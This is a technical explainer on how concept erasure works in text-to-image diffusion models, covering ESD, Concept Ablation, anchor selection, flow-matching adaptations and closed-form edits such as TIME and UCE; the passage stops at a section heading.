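# Concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models: how it works and how it handles prompts that avoid the erased name

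## How a prompt becomes an image, and what erasure changes

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Some papers call it concept unlearning. The concept may be an object such as a dog, a painter's style, a particular person, or a kind of content such as nudity. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, also includes abstract notions such as freedom. Most methods start from a word or phrase that names the concept, called the trigger, and change how the model responds to it. But people can get a picture of a dog without writing "dog", and it is much harder to predict how an edited model will respond to such a prompt. Following an ordinary prompt through an unedited model helps show why.

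### From words to picture

Most research on erasure began with Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models whose first versions appeared in August 2022. The models use latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Suppose the prompt is "a dog on a beach".

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers, also called an embedding). Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that a caption and its picture get similar vectors. A token's vector also depends on the words before it. The "dog" in "hot dog" gets a different vector from the "dog" in "a dog on the beach", and the vector for "beach" in the second phrase partly reflects the word "dog".

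The picture starts as random noise in a latent, a compressed version of an image, rather than in pixels. An autoencoder, a pair of networks, compresses images into latents and restores them. According to Stability AI, which released the model, the autoencoder in version 2 shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers for each remaining position. An image 512 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, becomes a 64 by 64 grid with 48 times fewer numbers.

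During training, the denoiser receives a caption's vectors and the latent of a real image with a known amount of random noise mixed in, and it predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Generation starts from pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise, the sampling program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats, typically about 50 times. Early steps set the composition before later ones add detail. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

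### Where the words come in

In Stable Diffusion the text vectors reach the image through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Each layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each position in the latent produces a query (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt produces a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each token, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Where a dog is forming, the token "dog" gets a large weight, and its value makes that patch of the image more like a dog. The two matrices that produce the keys and values act only on the text vectors, so they are an obvious place to edit.

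Self-attention uses the same arithmetic, but its queries, keys and values all come from the image, so the words of the prompt have no direct effect on it. A patch that already looks like a muzzle can influence the patch above it, where the ears should go.

That difference matters a great deal for erasure. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it, and mapped what each kind of layer contributed. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while self-attention supplied car features in both pictures. A single pair of images can't show how general this pattern is, but it does show that some parts of the pathway from prompt to image (text encoder, then cross-attention, then the rest of the denoiser) depend little on the name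 of the thing.

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent in stages and then expands it. Its convolutional layers handle local texture and shape. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the attention layers in version 1 are mainly at the lower-resolution stages.

Newer models mostly use a diffusion transformer, built from the same kind of blocks as a large language model. *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image as examples. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, that feeding a fixed text representation into the denoiser by cross-attention was not ideal. They instead put the text and image tokens into one sequence and let every token attend to every other, so the text still shapes the image, but the partly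 formed image also changes the text vectors in each block.

FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, works this way. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of "double-stream" blocks, which have separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks, in which text and image share weights. After the last block, the model discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens. FLUX also receives one pooled vector for the whole prompt, which controls scaling and gating inside the blocks (*SHIFT*, 2026).

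A method designed for the U-Net does not automatically work in FLUX. In Stable Diffusion 1, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors from the encoder, so an engineer can work out in advance what a given layer will do with "dog". In FLUX, only the first block receives the encoder's vectors unchanged, and by the tenth block the vector at the position of "dog" already depends on the image being generated.

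### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, and many erasure methods borrow its formula:

e = e(x) + a[e(x,c) − e(x)]

Here x is the noisy latent at the current step, and c is the set of text vectors for the prompt. The denoiser predicts the noise e(x,c) when given the prompt and e(x) when given the same latent with an empty prompt. The guidance scale is a, and the e on the left is the guided prediction, which the sampling program uses to remove noise.

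The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. With a = 0 the prompt has no effect, with a = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction, and a larger a exaggerates the prompt's influence. If one entry of e(x) is 0.2 and the same entry of e(x,c) is 0.3, setting a = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. A large value of a also makes the images more alike.

Ho and Salimans trained one network to make both predictions by randomly removing the condition from some training examples. They write the rule as (1 + w)e(x,c) − w·e(x), which is the same rule with a = 1 + w. The method is called classifier-free guidance because an earlier technique needed a separate image classifier to steer generation.

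Reversing the bracket's sign pushes the image away from whatever c describes. This is called negative guidance, and one early family of erasure methods uses it to produce training targets.

### A test set and its detectors

Researchers comparing methods for keeping content out of images need prompts that tend to produce that content and a way to score thousands of images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) provided Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that later erasure papers used. The prompts fall into seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity).

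How they collected the prompts explains much about later results. They ran 26 search terms through Lexica, an online collection of prompts that users had given to Stable Diffusion, and took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each term. Lexica ranks its results by how closely the image matches the search term, so prompts entered I2P because of the images they had produced, whatever their wording. A standard toxicity scorer for text rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. A prompt can mention nudity without being toxic, but Gandikota and colleagues also observe that many I2P prompts contain no explicit term.

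Schramowski and colleagues checked the images with two automatic detectors. NudeNet detects body parts and labels them as covered or exposed. Q16 covers a wider range of content. It was trained on images that people in the United States had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (praiseworthy), and it learned to flag those with an average rating below 2.5. An image counts as inappropriate if either detector flags it.

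Both make mistakes. Schramowski and colleagues put the false alarm rate at roughly 9%, so a model that produced nothing objectionable would still appear to fail about one time in eleven. Papers also define nudity differently. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while Gandikota and colleagues counted several other exposed body parts, so their figures can't be compared.

Checking images for harmless concepts also requires a detector, usually an ordinary image classifier. Gandikota and colleagues prompted unedited Stable Diffusion with the names of ten kinds of object and ran a classifier on the images. The classifier recognised 99.6% of the French horns but only 15.6% of the cassette players, so a low score after erasure means little without the score from before.

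### Three alternatives, and what they cost

Removing the unwanted images from the training data seems the most thorough option. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the model from scratch on a subset of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web, after removing those that a classifier had marked as likely to be pornographic. Gandikota and colleagues say the training took 150,000 GPU-hours.

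They then generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and ran NudeNet on the results. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, about 17% of the total. Version 2.0, which required a complete retraining, produced 417, or about 9%. Some of those 417 are surely false alarms. If both counts contain a similar number of them, the real reduction was larger than the raw 48%, but their manual check still found nudity in version 2.0's output. Schramowski and colleagues, who used a narrower rule for nudity and added the Q16 detector, found a smaller improvement, with the share of flagged images in the sexual category falling from 35% to 29%. They point out that the filtering covered the denoiser's training data but left the pre-trained text encoder unchanged.

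After the filtering, users also reported worse images and protested. Stability's chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, replied that people could fine-tune the model on the removed content themselves, as The Decoder reported in *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. He was conceding that fine-tuning can restore what filtering removes. Filtering can't address a problem that arises after training, such as a living artist objecting to imitations, without retraining the model from scratch. Developers still filter, though. Esser and colleagues removed sexual content from the data for Stable Diffusion 3 before training it.

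Checking the prompt or the finished image takes far fewer resources and leaves the model unchanged. A list of forbidden words catches only prompts that use those words, and many prompts in I2P don't. Checking the image avoids that weakness. *DiffGuard* (2024) explains that the checker released with Stable Diffusion turns each finished image into a CLIP vector and measures its similarity to 17 stored vectors for sensitive concepts. If the image is too similar to any of them, the program withholds it. The developers published the 17 vectors without saying which concepts they represent. Schramowski and colleagues found that the checker raised too many false alarms for their own experiments, though they thought it suitable for warning users.

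The remaining alternative steps in while the image is forming. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues published together with I2P, adds a term to the guidance formula:

e = e(x) + a[e(x,c) − e(x) − g], with g = m[e(x,s) − e(x)]

The new symbol s stands for the text vectors of a written list of unwanted things, so e(x,s) is the noise the denoiser would predict if someone had asked for them. The term g subtracts that influence. The weight m has a separate value for each entry of the latent and is zero wherever the prompt's prediction is far enough from the unwanted one, which is meant to leave unrelated parts of the picture unchanged. The method can also start a few steps late, so that the composition forms first.

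On I2P, the share of flagged images fell from 39% to 29% at the weakest setting and to 9% at the strongest, which is about the detectors' false-alarm rate. Replacing the empty prompt with the list of unwanted concepts, as users often do, gave 18%. The effect on image quality is less clear. Schramowski and colleagues reported that FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs where lower is better, rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the strongest setting, though most human raters judged the images at least as good as before. Gandikota and colleagues measured an FID of 25.3 at the same setting. The method also takes more computation, because each step needs three noise predictions instead of the two used in ordinary guidance.

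### Why change the weights

These measures may be good enough for a company that runs its model on its own servers, since users have no access to the code. But Stability AI published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and anyone who has them can run the model without the checker or the extra guidance term. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that Lexica, a public image-generation service, was apparently already producing images that the official checker would have withheld.

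That left model publishers with a choice between expensive retraining and safeguards that a user could leave out. Gandikota and colleagues proposed altering the trained weights directly, in a short run of extra training that needs only the concept's name and no new images. The publisher could then release the altered model, with no separate filter for a user to switch off. Their paper's claim that nobody can circumvent such an erasure, even with access to the weights, was too strong. Two years later, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) reviewed a whole class of attacks on erased models.

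Publishers can combine safeguards. Batifol and colleagues report that Black Forest Labs used both classifier-based filtering and adversarial training to block two kinds of illegal or abusive imagery in FLUX.1 Kontext.

### The name and the thing

Kim and Qi formally state the goal of erasure as ensuring that, when a prompt includes the target concept, the model's output does not belong to the set of images typical of that concept. It is hard to determine which prompts include a concept because an erasure method receives only a trigger, such as the word "dog", while the concept covers everything people would recognise as a dog in a picture, and no list of words fully defines it. An edit could therefore completely break the link between the word and the animal without reducing the denoiser's ability to form an image of a dog.

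Three kinds of prompt test for this. A direct prompt names the target concept, as "a dog on a beach" does. Even a direct prompt can name the concept without using the trigger, because "a hound on a beach" names the same animal with a word the method may never have received.

An indirect prompt is readable and evokes the concept without naming it, as "a loyal pet with a wagging tail, fetching a stick" does for a dog. Some papers call such prompts implicit. For the Eiffel Tower, Gandikota and colleagues wrote phrases such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and "The metallic lacework giant of Paris". People can write indirect prompts without trying to defeat the erasure. The users whose prompts ended up in I2P were mostly describing pictures they wanted.

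An adversarial prompt is an input optimised to make an erased model produce the target concept. A program searches for it, often with access to the model's internals, and the result may be a string of fragments that no person would type. If the prompt works, it shows that the model can still produce the concept when someone deliberately tries to elicit it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where an erased concept, such as a dog, is more likely to reappear through an indirect prompt.

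## Fine-tuning a model away from a named concept

Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. It changes the denoiser so that a trigger word such as "dog" steers the image away from dogs, and it leaves the text encoder unchanged. Researchers in 2026 still compare new methods with ESD, and some of those methods reuse its formula.

### From an aim to a training target

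The derivation begins with the images that the edited model should produce:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η

For the moment, x is a picture and c is the target concept. P_old(x) is the probability that the original model produces x without a prompt, and P_old(c|x) is the probability that c describes x. Dividing by P_old(c|x) makes pictures of the concept rarer, and η (eta) sets how much rarer. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, and "dog" describes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.01. The edited model should then produce the second picture 90 times as often as the first if η = 1, and 8,100 times as often if η = 2.

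The original model has no classifier that supplies P_old(c|x), but Bayes' rule rewrites it as P_old(x|c)P(c)/P_old(x). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

log P_new(x) = log P_old(x) − η[log P_old(x|c) − log P_old(x)] + constant

The constant absorbs P(c), which doesn't depend on the picture. The next step is to take the gradient with respect to x, meaning the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its probability fastest. The constant then drops out. A denoiser already supplies the remaining gradients, because its noise prediction is the gradient multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the noise level. The same number multiplies every term, so it cancels:

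target = e_old(x) − η[e_old(x,c) − e_old(x)]

Here x is again the noisy latent, and c is the set of text vectors for the trigger. This is classifier-free guidance with a guidance scale of −η.

The derivation describes a model that avoids dogs even without a prompt, but the training applies the target only to the edited model's prediction for the prompt "dog".

### The training loop

Training starts with two identical copies of the denoiser. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher, and the other changes. Each update has four steps:

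1. The changing copy, prompted with the trigger, partly denoises some random noise. This produces the latent x.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in x twice, once with the trigger and once with an empty prompt.
3. The training program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. It adjusts the changing copy so that its own prediction for x, given the trigger, moves closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 1,000 updates, using one latent per update. This doesn't require collecting pictures of the concept being erased, such as dogs, because the model generates the partly denoised images it trains on.

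If the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one entry of the latent with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "dog", then with η = 1 the target for that entry is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The copy has to stay frozen because one that had already reached −0.1 with "dog" would compute a new target of 0.2 − (−0.1 − 0.2) = 0.5, the value that training had just removed.

Guidance then amplifies the change. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction for this entry is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. After erasure it is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, assuming the prediction for the empty prompt is still 0.2, which nothing in the loss guarantees. Under that assumption, a user who raises the guidance scale to make the picture follow the prompt more closely pushes the erased model further from the dog.

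The loss measures the model's error only at the embedding of the trigger, so it doesn't constrain any other prompt. The response to "hound", or even to "a dog on a beach", changes only because the same weights process every prompt, and the loss doesn't determine how far that change spreads.

In a small experiment in the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. The researchers report similar results when they erased the name and prompted with the descriptions. They conclude that the method responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to particular words. The edit clearly affects prompts other than the erased one, but the edited models still drew the tower nearly half as often as the original.

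### Which layers to change

The loop can train any subset of the denoiser's weights, and the choice affects how much the erasure depends on the trigger. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the denoiser. ESD-u (u for "unconditional") changes the other layers, which depend much less on the prompt's wording.

Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x removed it mainly from pictures whose prompts named him. ESD-u also removed parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. They therefore recommended ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity, which a model can produce even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

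Their results on I2P, the set of real users' prompts, support that advice. Before erasure, the combined detectors flagged 35% of images from prompts in the sexual category. With η = 3, the figure was 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u. Since many of those prompts contain no explicit term, changing the layers that don't read the text helped with indirect prompts. But every training example for ESD-u used the word "nudity", so its effect on other wordings was a by-product that the loss didn't require.

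### What ESD removed

On the full I2P set, ESD-u with η = 1 cut the number of images with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134. Retraining on filtered data reduced it only to 417.

To test the erasure of artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to compare an image with five real works by an artist and rate from 1 to 5 their confidence that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged 3.85, and the original model's imitations averaged 3.21. Imitations of erased artists scored 1.12 with ESD-x, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 with the artist's name in a negative prompt. For artists whom ESD-x had not erased, the score for imitations fell slightly, to 2.92.

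Objects were harder to erase. The researchers trained ten ESD-u models, each erasing one kind of object, and ran an image classifier on 500 images per object. The average share of images in which the classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. The share fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns, but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for churches. The church model had mostly learned to leave out crosses, and the parachute model to leave out the ribs of the canopy. A model that can lower its loss by removing an object's most distinctive detail may leave the rest of the object in place.

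Erasing one object also reduced recognition of the nine objects that the model was supposed to keep, from 78.2% to 63.2% on average and to 49.4% when the erased object was the French horn.

Raising η makes the erasure stronger but increases this damage. With η at 1, 3 and 10, ESD-u removed 83%, 88% and 92% of the nudity cases, while the accuracy of its images of unrelated objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. The extra erasure was probably small because a larger η strengthens the push at the trigger without adding new prompts to the training.

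### Redirecting the concept to an anchor

Negative guidance doesn't specify what should appear in place of the dog. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), released in the same month as ESD, introduced Concept Ablation. This method redirects the target concept to a chosen replacement, called an anchor, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat (an internet-famous cat) or "painting" for Van Gogh's paintings.

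The aim is for the pictures that follow "Grumpy Cat" to have the same probability distribution as the pictures that follow "cat". Kumari and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each denoising step draws from a bell curve whose width is the same for both prompts, so the divergence depends only on the distance between the two centres, and these depend on the noise predictions. The loss is therefore the difference between

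e(x, "a cute little cat") and e(x, "a cute little Grumpy Cat")

Training changes the second prediction to match the first. In the one-entry example, suppose the prediction for "animal" is 0.4. Redirecting "dog" to "animal" moves the prediction for "dog" from 0.5 to 0.4, and guidance at 7.5 then gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.7, the same as for "animal". ESD with η = 0 is equivalent to redirection with the empty prompt as the anchor, and a positive η pushes the prediction past the empty prompt's prediction.

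Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them and added noise to the pictures to get x. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", a second term in the loss trains the model to keep drawing ordinary cats. Erasing each concept took about five minutes.

The Concept Ablation paper also tested the more obvious approach of maximising the model's training loss on pictures of the target. Longer training made the pictures noisier, and similar concepts deteriorated more than they did with an anchor. Concept Ablation itself worked for four characters and four painters. On eight prompts that tended to reproduce a picture from the training data, it also cut the share of near-copies from 60.1% to 0.3%.

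In one comparison, changing only the embedding of a character's name removed the character at least as well as changing the cross-attention layers, as long as the user spelled the name correctly. With the embedding edit, a small spelling mistake brought the character back. The cross-attention edit handled misspellings better, presumably because a misspelled name still produces a similar vector, which the edited layers also process.

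After Kumari and colleagues redirected Van Gogh's style to generic painting, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting of that name. They could fix this by erasing the title as well, once they knew about the problem. Gandikota and colleagues had erased *The Starry Night* with little effect on the rest of Van Gogh's style. This is useful for removing a single painting, but someone who wants to remove the whole style has to find every title that evokes it.

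The two teams disagreed about permanence. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent their erasure, but they hadn't tested it against further training or a search for adversarial prompts. Kumari and colleagues wrote that a user with the weights could train the concept back in after their own method had removed it, and that someone without the weights might still find an adversarial prompt that worked.

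### Choosing the anchor

Kumari and colleagues considered their method robust to the choice of anchor because it still erased Grumpy Cat when they replaced the anchor "cat" with "British Shorthair cat" or "Felidae" (the cat family). But this test covered only one target, and all three anchors refer to cats.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested the question more widely and concluded that a fixed generic anchor is a poor choice. They took 25 kinds of object in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment) and measured how erasing one affected a classifier's recognition of the others. Erasing the English springer spaniel with the empty prompt as the anchor removed it completely and badly damaged the other four dog breeds. The vehicles, instruments and buildings were unharmed except for the oboe and the bell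 cote (a small housing for church bells), which the original model already drew poorly and which got worse whichever object the researchers erased.

They then erased one object from each group, using seven different anchors. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least, because "waste collection vehicle" still means a garbage truck. Unrelated words did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best anchor for preserving other concepts was always a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck. It did better than the general word for the group, such as "dog", the kind of anchor Kumari and colleagues had used.

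This is likely because a close relative requires a smaller change. The two predictions already match on fur, legs and grass, so training only has to alter what distinguishes one spaniel from another. The prediction for an empty prompt has none of these shared features, so training toward it also has to change weights that the model uses for other dogs.

Bui and colleagues turned this into a method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, that searches for the anchor during training. At each step, it looks for a mixture of words whose prediction is far from the target's and has already been heavily disturbed by the edit. The first criterion rules out synonyms, and the second favours close relatives, which the edit disturbs most. The method then redirects the target to that mixture while holding the mixture's own prediction steady. When the researchers erased five objects at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4,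 the classifier still recognised the five they wanted to keep in 73.6% of images, compared with 78.0% before erasure. The figure was 41.2% for ESD and 44.2% for Concept Ablation. All three methods removed the targets from at least 95% of images.

The choice of anchor can also determine whether the target disappears at all. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for anchors that belong to the target's category but lack its defining features. A language model proposes candidates. The method discards those that evoke the same associations as the target, and prefers those that read naturally in the target's place in a sentence. The researchers applied the anchors with an erasure method that computes the new weights by formula instead of training. The table gives the percentage of images that a CLIP classifier still assigned to the target after erasure from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

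| Target | Empty prompt | General word (such as "sky") | Selected relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 97.5 | 74.5 | 3.0 |
| Corgi | 17.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Pig | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mean of nine targets | 45.9 | 35.6 | 0.5 |

With the empty prompt as the anchor, fine-tuning nearly removed the pig but hardly changed the dog. The selected anchor worked on both. It also worked better on synonyms and variants of the target's name. Images generated from those words matched the target 94.6% of the time on average in the original model, 49.5% after erasure with the empty prompt, and 7.6% after erasure with the selected anchor. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the anchor's effect, because Zhang and colleagues also gave their own version a list of nearby concepts to protect. But such a list should, if anything, weaken the erasure, so the anchor probably accounts for most of the improvement.

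They also found that the choice of anchor matters more for broad concepts such as "dog" than for narrow ones such as "corgi". That would explain why Kumari and colleagues saw no problem, since Grumpy Cat is a single animal. Generic anchors are still common. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) uses "person" for every celebrity and "cat" for Grumpy Cat.

### Flow-matching models

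Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 don't predict noise. They use flow matching, in which training mixes a picture and noise along a straight line,

x = (1 − t) · picture + t · noise

with t between 0 and 1. The network predicts the velocity v, which is the noise minus the picture, and generation follows that velocity backwards from pure noise. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of its FLUX experiments because ESD works on predicted noise.

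That isn't a real obstacle. Rearranging the equation gives v = (noise − x)/(1 − t), so a noise prediction converts directly into a velocity and back. ESD's target adds 1 + η times one prediction to −η times another. These weights sum to 1, so the formula keeps the same form after the conversion:

target = v_old(x) − η[v_old(x,c) − v_old(x)]

*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. Redirection carries over in the same way, and *GEM* (2026) trains the model so that its velocity for the target concept matches a teacher's velocity for an anchor.

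The choice of layers is harder to transfer to FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers and so no exact counterparts to ESD-x and ESD-u. Fan and colleagues report that methods designed for cross-attention remove concepts only partly in FLUX. They train a small set of added weights with the formula above and a penalty on the rest of the model's attention to the target's tokens. FLUX also uses a second text encoder, T5, whose vectors for single words are a poor guide to meaning. Among some 30,000 words, the nearest to "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that finds synonyms or anchors by comparing word vectors would therefore perform badly with T5.

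*FlowErase-RL* (2026) tests ESD on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell only from 602 to 419. In a test on ten kinds of object, recognition of the erased object fell to 54.8% of its original level and recognition of the other nine fell to 55.4% of theirs, so ESD harmed the objects it was meant to keep about as much as the one it was meant to remove. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original ESD results work out to 16% for the erased objects and 81% for the others.

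Part of the difference may come from guidance. The researchers, who developed a competing method, ran FLUX.1 Schnell at its default scale of 1, where the guided prediction is the same as the ordinary one. At that scale, the entry in the worked example would go from 0.5 to −0.1 instead of from 2.45 to −2.05, so ESD loses most of its amplification. The test doesn't separate the effect of guidance from that of the change in architecture.

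### Erasure as reward optimisation

One competing method uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, which scores finished pictures instead of using a target prediction. For each prompt, the model generates a group of pictures, and a reward function gives each one a number. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. It then adjusts the model to make pictures with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and limits the size of each update.

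The erasure reward uses pairs of prompts, one with the target concept and one without. The model generates an image from the first prompt, and the reward is the CLIP similarity between that image and the second prompt. For nudity, the reward also includes a detector's output. The second prompt thus serves as an anchor, but the reward does not prescribe a particular image to match it.

A second reward protects the model's handling of other concepts. The model generates images from unrelated prompts and scores well if each image matches its prompt and stays close to a reference image. Each training batch uses one reward or the other. The program assigns more batches to the second reward when erasure is going well and fewer when it slips.

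On FLUX.1 Schnell, *FlowErase-RL* reports that this reduced detections of exposed body parts from 602 to 53. Recognition of the erased objects fell to 0.77% of its original level, while recognition of other objects stayed at 98.1%. Even "church", which had been hard to erase with ESD, fell to 4.2%. The training and the test for nudity used different detectors, so it is less likely that the model only learned to evade one of them.

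The object results are evidence only about prompts that name the object. The training prompts came from templates such as "an image of a church on a road", and the test prompt was "an image of a church". A reward based on the finished picture could penalise a church however the prompt was worded, but the model was never trained on prompts that described one without using the word. The I2P figure is better evidence about indirect prompts.

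The gains also depended on the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same method cut the detections from 743 to 29, but FID, a measure of distance from real photographs, rose from 34.9 to 56.4. Erasing ten objects from FLUX at once also raised FID, from 43.6 to 75.1.

Some of the same researchers addressed this in August 2026 with *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They first used rewards to make twelve models, each missing one concept, and then trained a single student model to imitate all of them. The student generates its own half-finished pictures from a prompt naming one of the concepts, and at each step the teacher for that concept supplies the prediction the student should have made. The unedited model acts as a thirteenth teacher for ordinary captions. This is close to ESD's original loop, except that the teachers have already learned what to draw in place of the erased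 concept.

Erasing all twelve concepts reduced recognition of the ten objects to 0.62% of its original level. FID was 42.1, slightly better than the unedited model's. When Sun and colleagues used ESD to erase the same twelve concepts together, recognition of the objects remained at 84.9% of its original level.

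## Rewriting the link between words and images by formula

ESD and its successors change a model through many small training steps. The two matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention can be changed without training or pictures, because they act only on the text vectors. An engineer who knows which key and value "horse" should produce can calculate the new weights from a formula. Kim and Qi treat these closed-form edits as a separate family of erasure methods.

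### TIME and the blue roses

The first such edit of a text-to-image model had nothing to do with erasure. Asked for "a pack of roses", Stable Diffusion draws red ones, and Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted to change defaults of this kind. Their method, TIME, takes a source prompt ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt ("a pack of blue roses") and pairs up the words they share. The vector for "roses" in the second prompt already carries some of the meaning of "blue", because the text encoder mixes in the preceding words, so TIME can ignore the token "blue" itself. In each layer it then looks for the matrix W that minimises

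Σ ‖Wc − W_old c*‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

Here c is the vector for a word in the source prompt, c* is the vector for the same word in the destination prompt, and W_old is the original matrix. The first term moves the output for plain "roses" towards the original matrix's output for blue roses. The second term penalises any change to the matrix, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Both terms are squares of expressions linear in W, so the minimum has an exact formula.

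Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters. Orgad and colleagues changed all of these matrices in about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Tests of the method covered 104 edits. One changed "a dog" to "a green dog", which should also turn puppies and chihuahuas green but leave cats and wolves unchanged. CLIP classified 88% of images from the edited prompts as showing the intended change, up from 11% before the edit. For related prompts, the share rose from 12% to 69%. For prompts that the edit should not have affected, the share of images without the change fell from 90% to 68%.

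The edit spreads to puppies and wolves for the same reason. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so an edit to one vector changes the output for every vector that overlaps with it, and "puppy" and "wolf" both overlap with "dog". Raising λ protects wolves but leaves more puppies unchanged. Orgad and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to correct gender stereotypes in several professions at once. Editing the model to generate more images of women as software developers also made it generate more images of women as chief executives.

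### Adding a list of things to keep

TIME's penalty protects all directions equally. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same. Researchers from ESD and TIME worked on the method, called UCE, which became the usual starting point for later formulas.

Let c be the embedding of a trigger, a the embedding of its anchor, and v* = W_old a the output that the trigger should now produce. Let p be an embedding on the preserved list. UCE minimises

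Σ ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W_old p‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to erase and the second covers the preserved ones. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero. After dividing by 2, this gives

Σ (Wc − v*)cᵀ + Σ (Wp − W_old p)pᵀ = 0

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so ccᵀ is a square matrix. Moving everything without the new W to the right gives

W(Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ) = Σ v*cᵀ + Σ W_old ppᵀ

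and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

W = (Σ v*cᵀ + Σ W_old ppᵀ)(Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together span the embedding space. Stable Diffusion 1 uses embeddings of 768 numbers, and each concept adds at most one dimension, so short lists aren't enough. UCE therefore adds every coordinate axis to the preserved list. If that list contains only the axes, with weight λ, the formula reduces to TIME's.

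The program repeats the calculation for the keys and the values in each layer. For an artist's name, Gandikota and colleagues used an anchor such as "art", and for nudity they used the empty prompt.

### A horse in three dimensions

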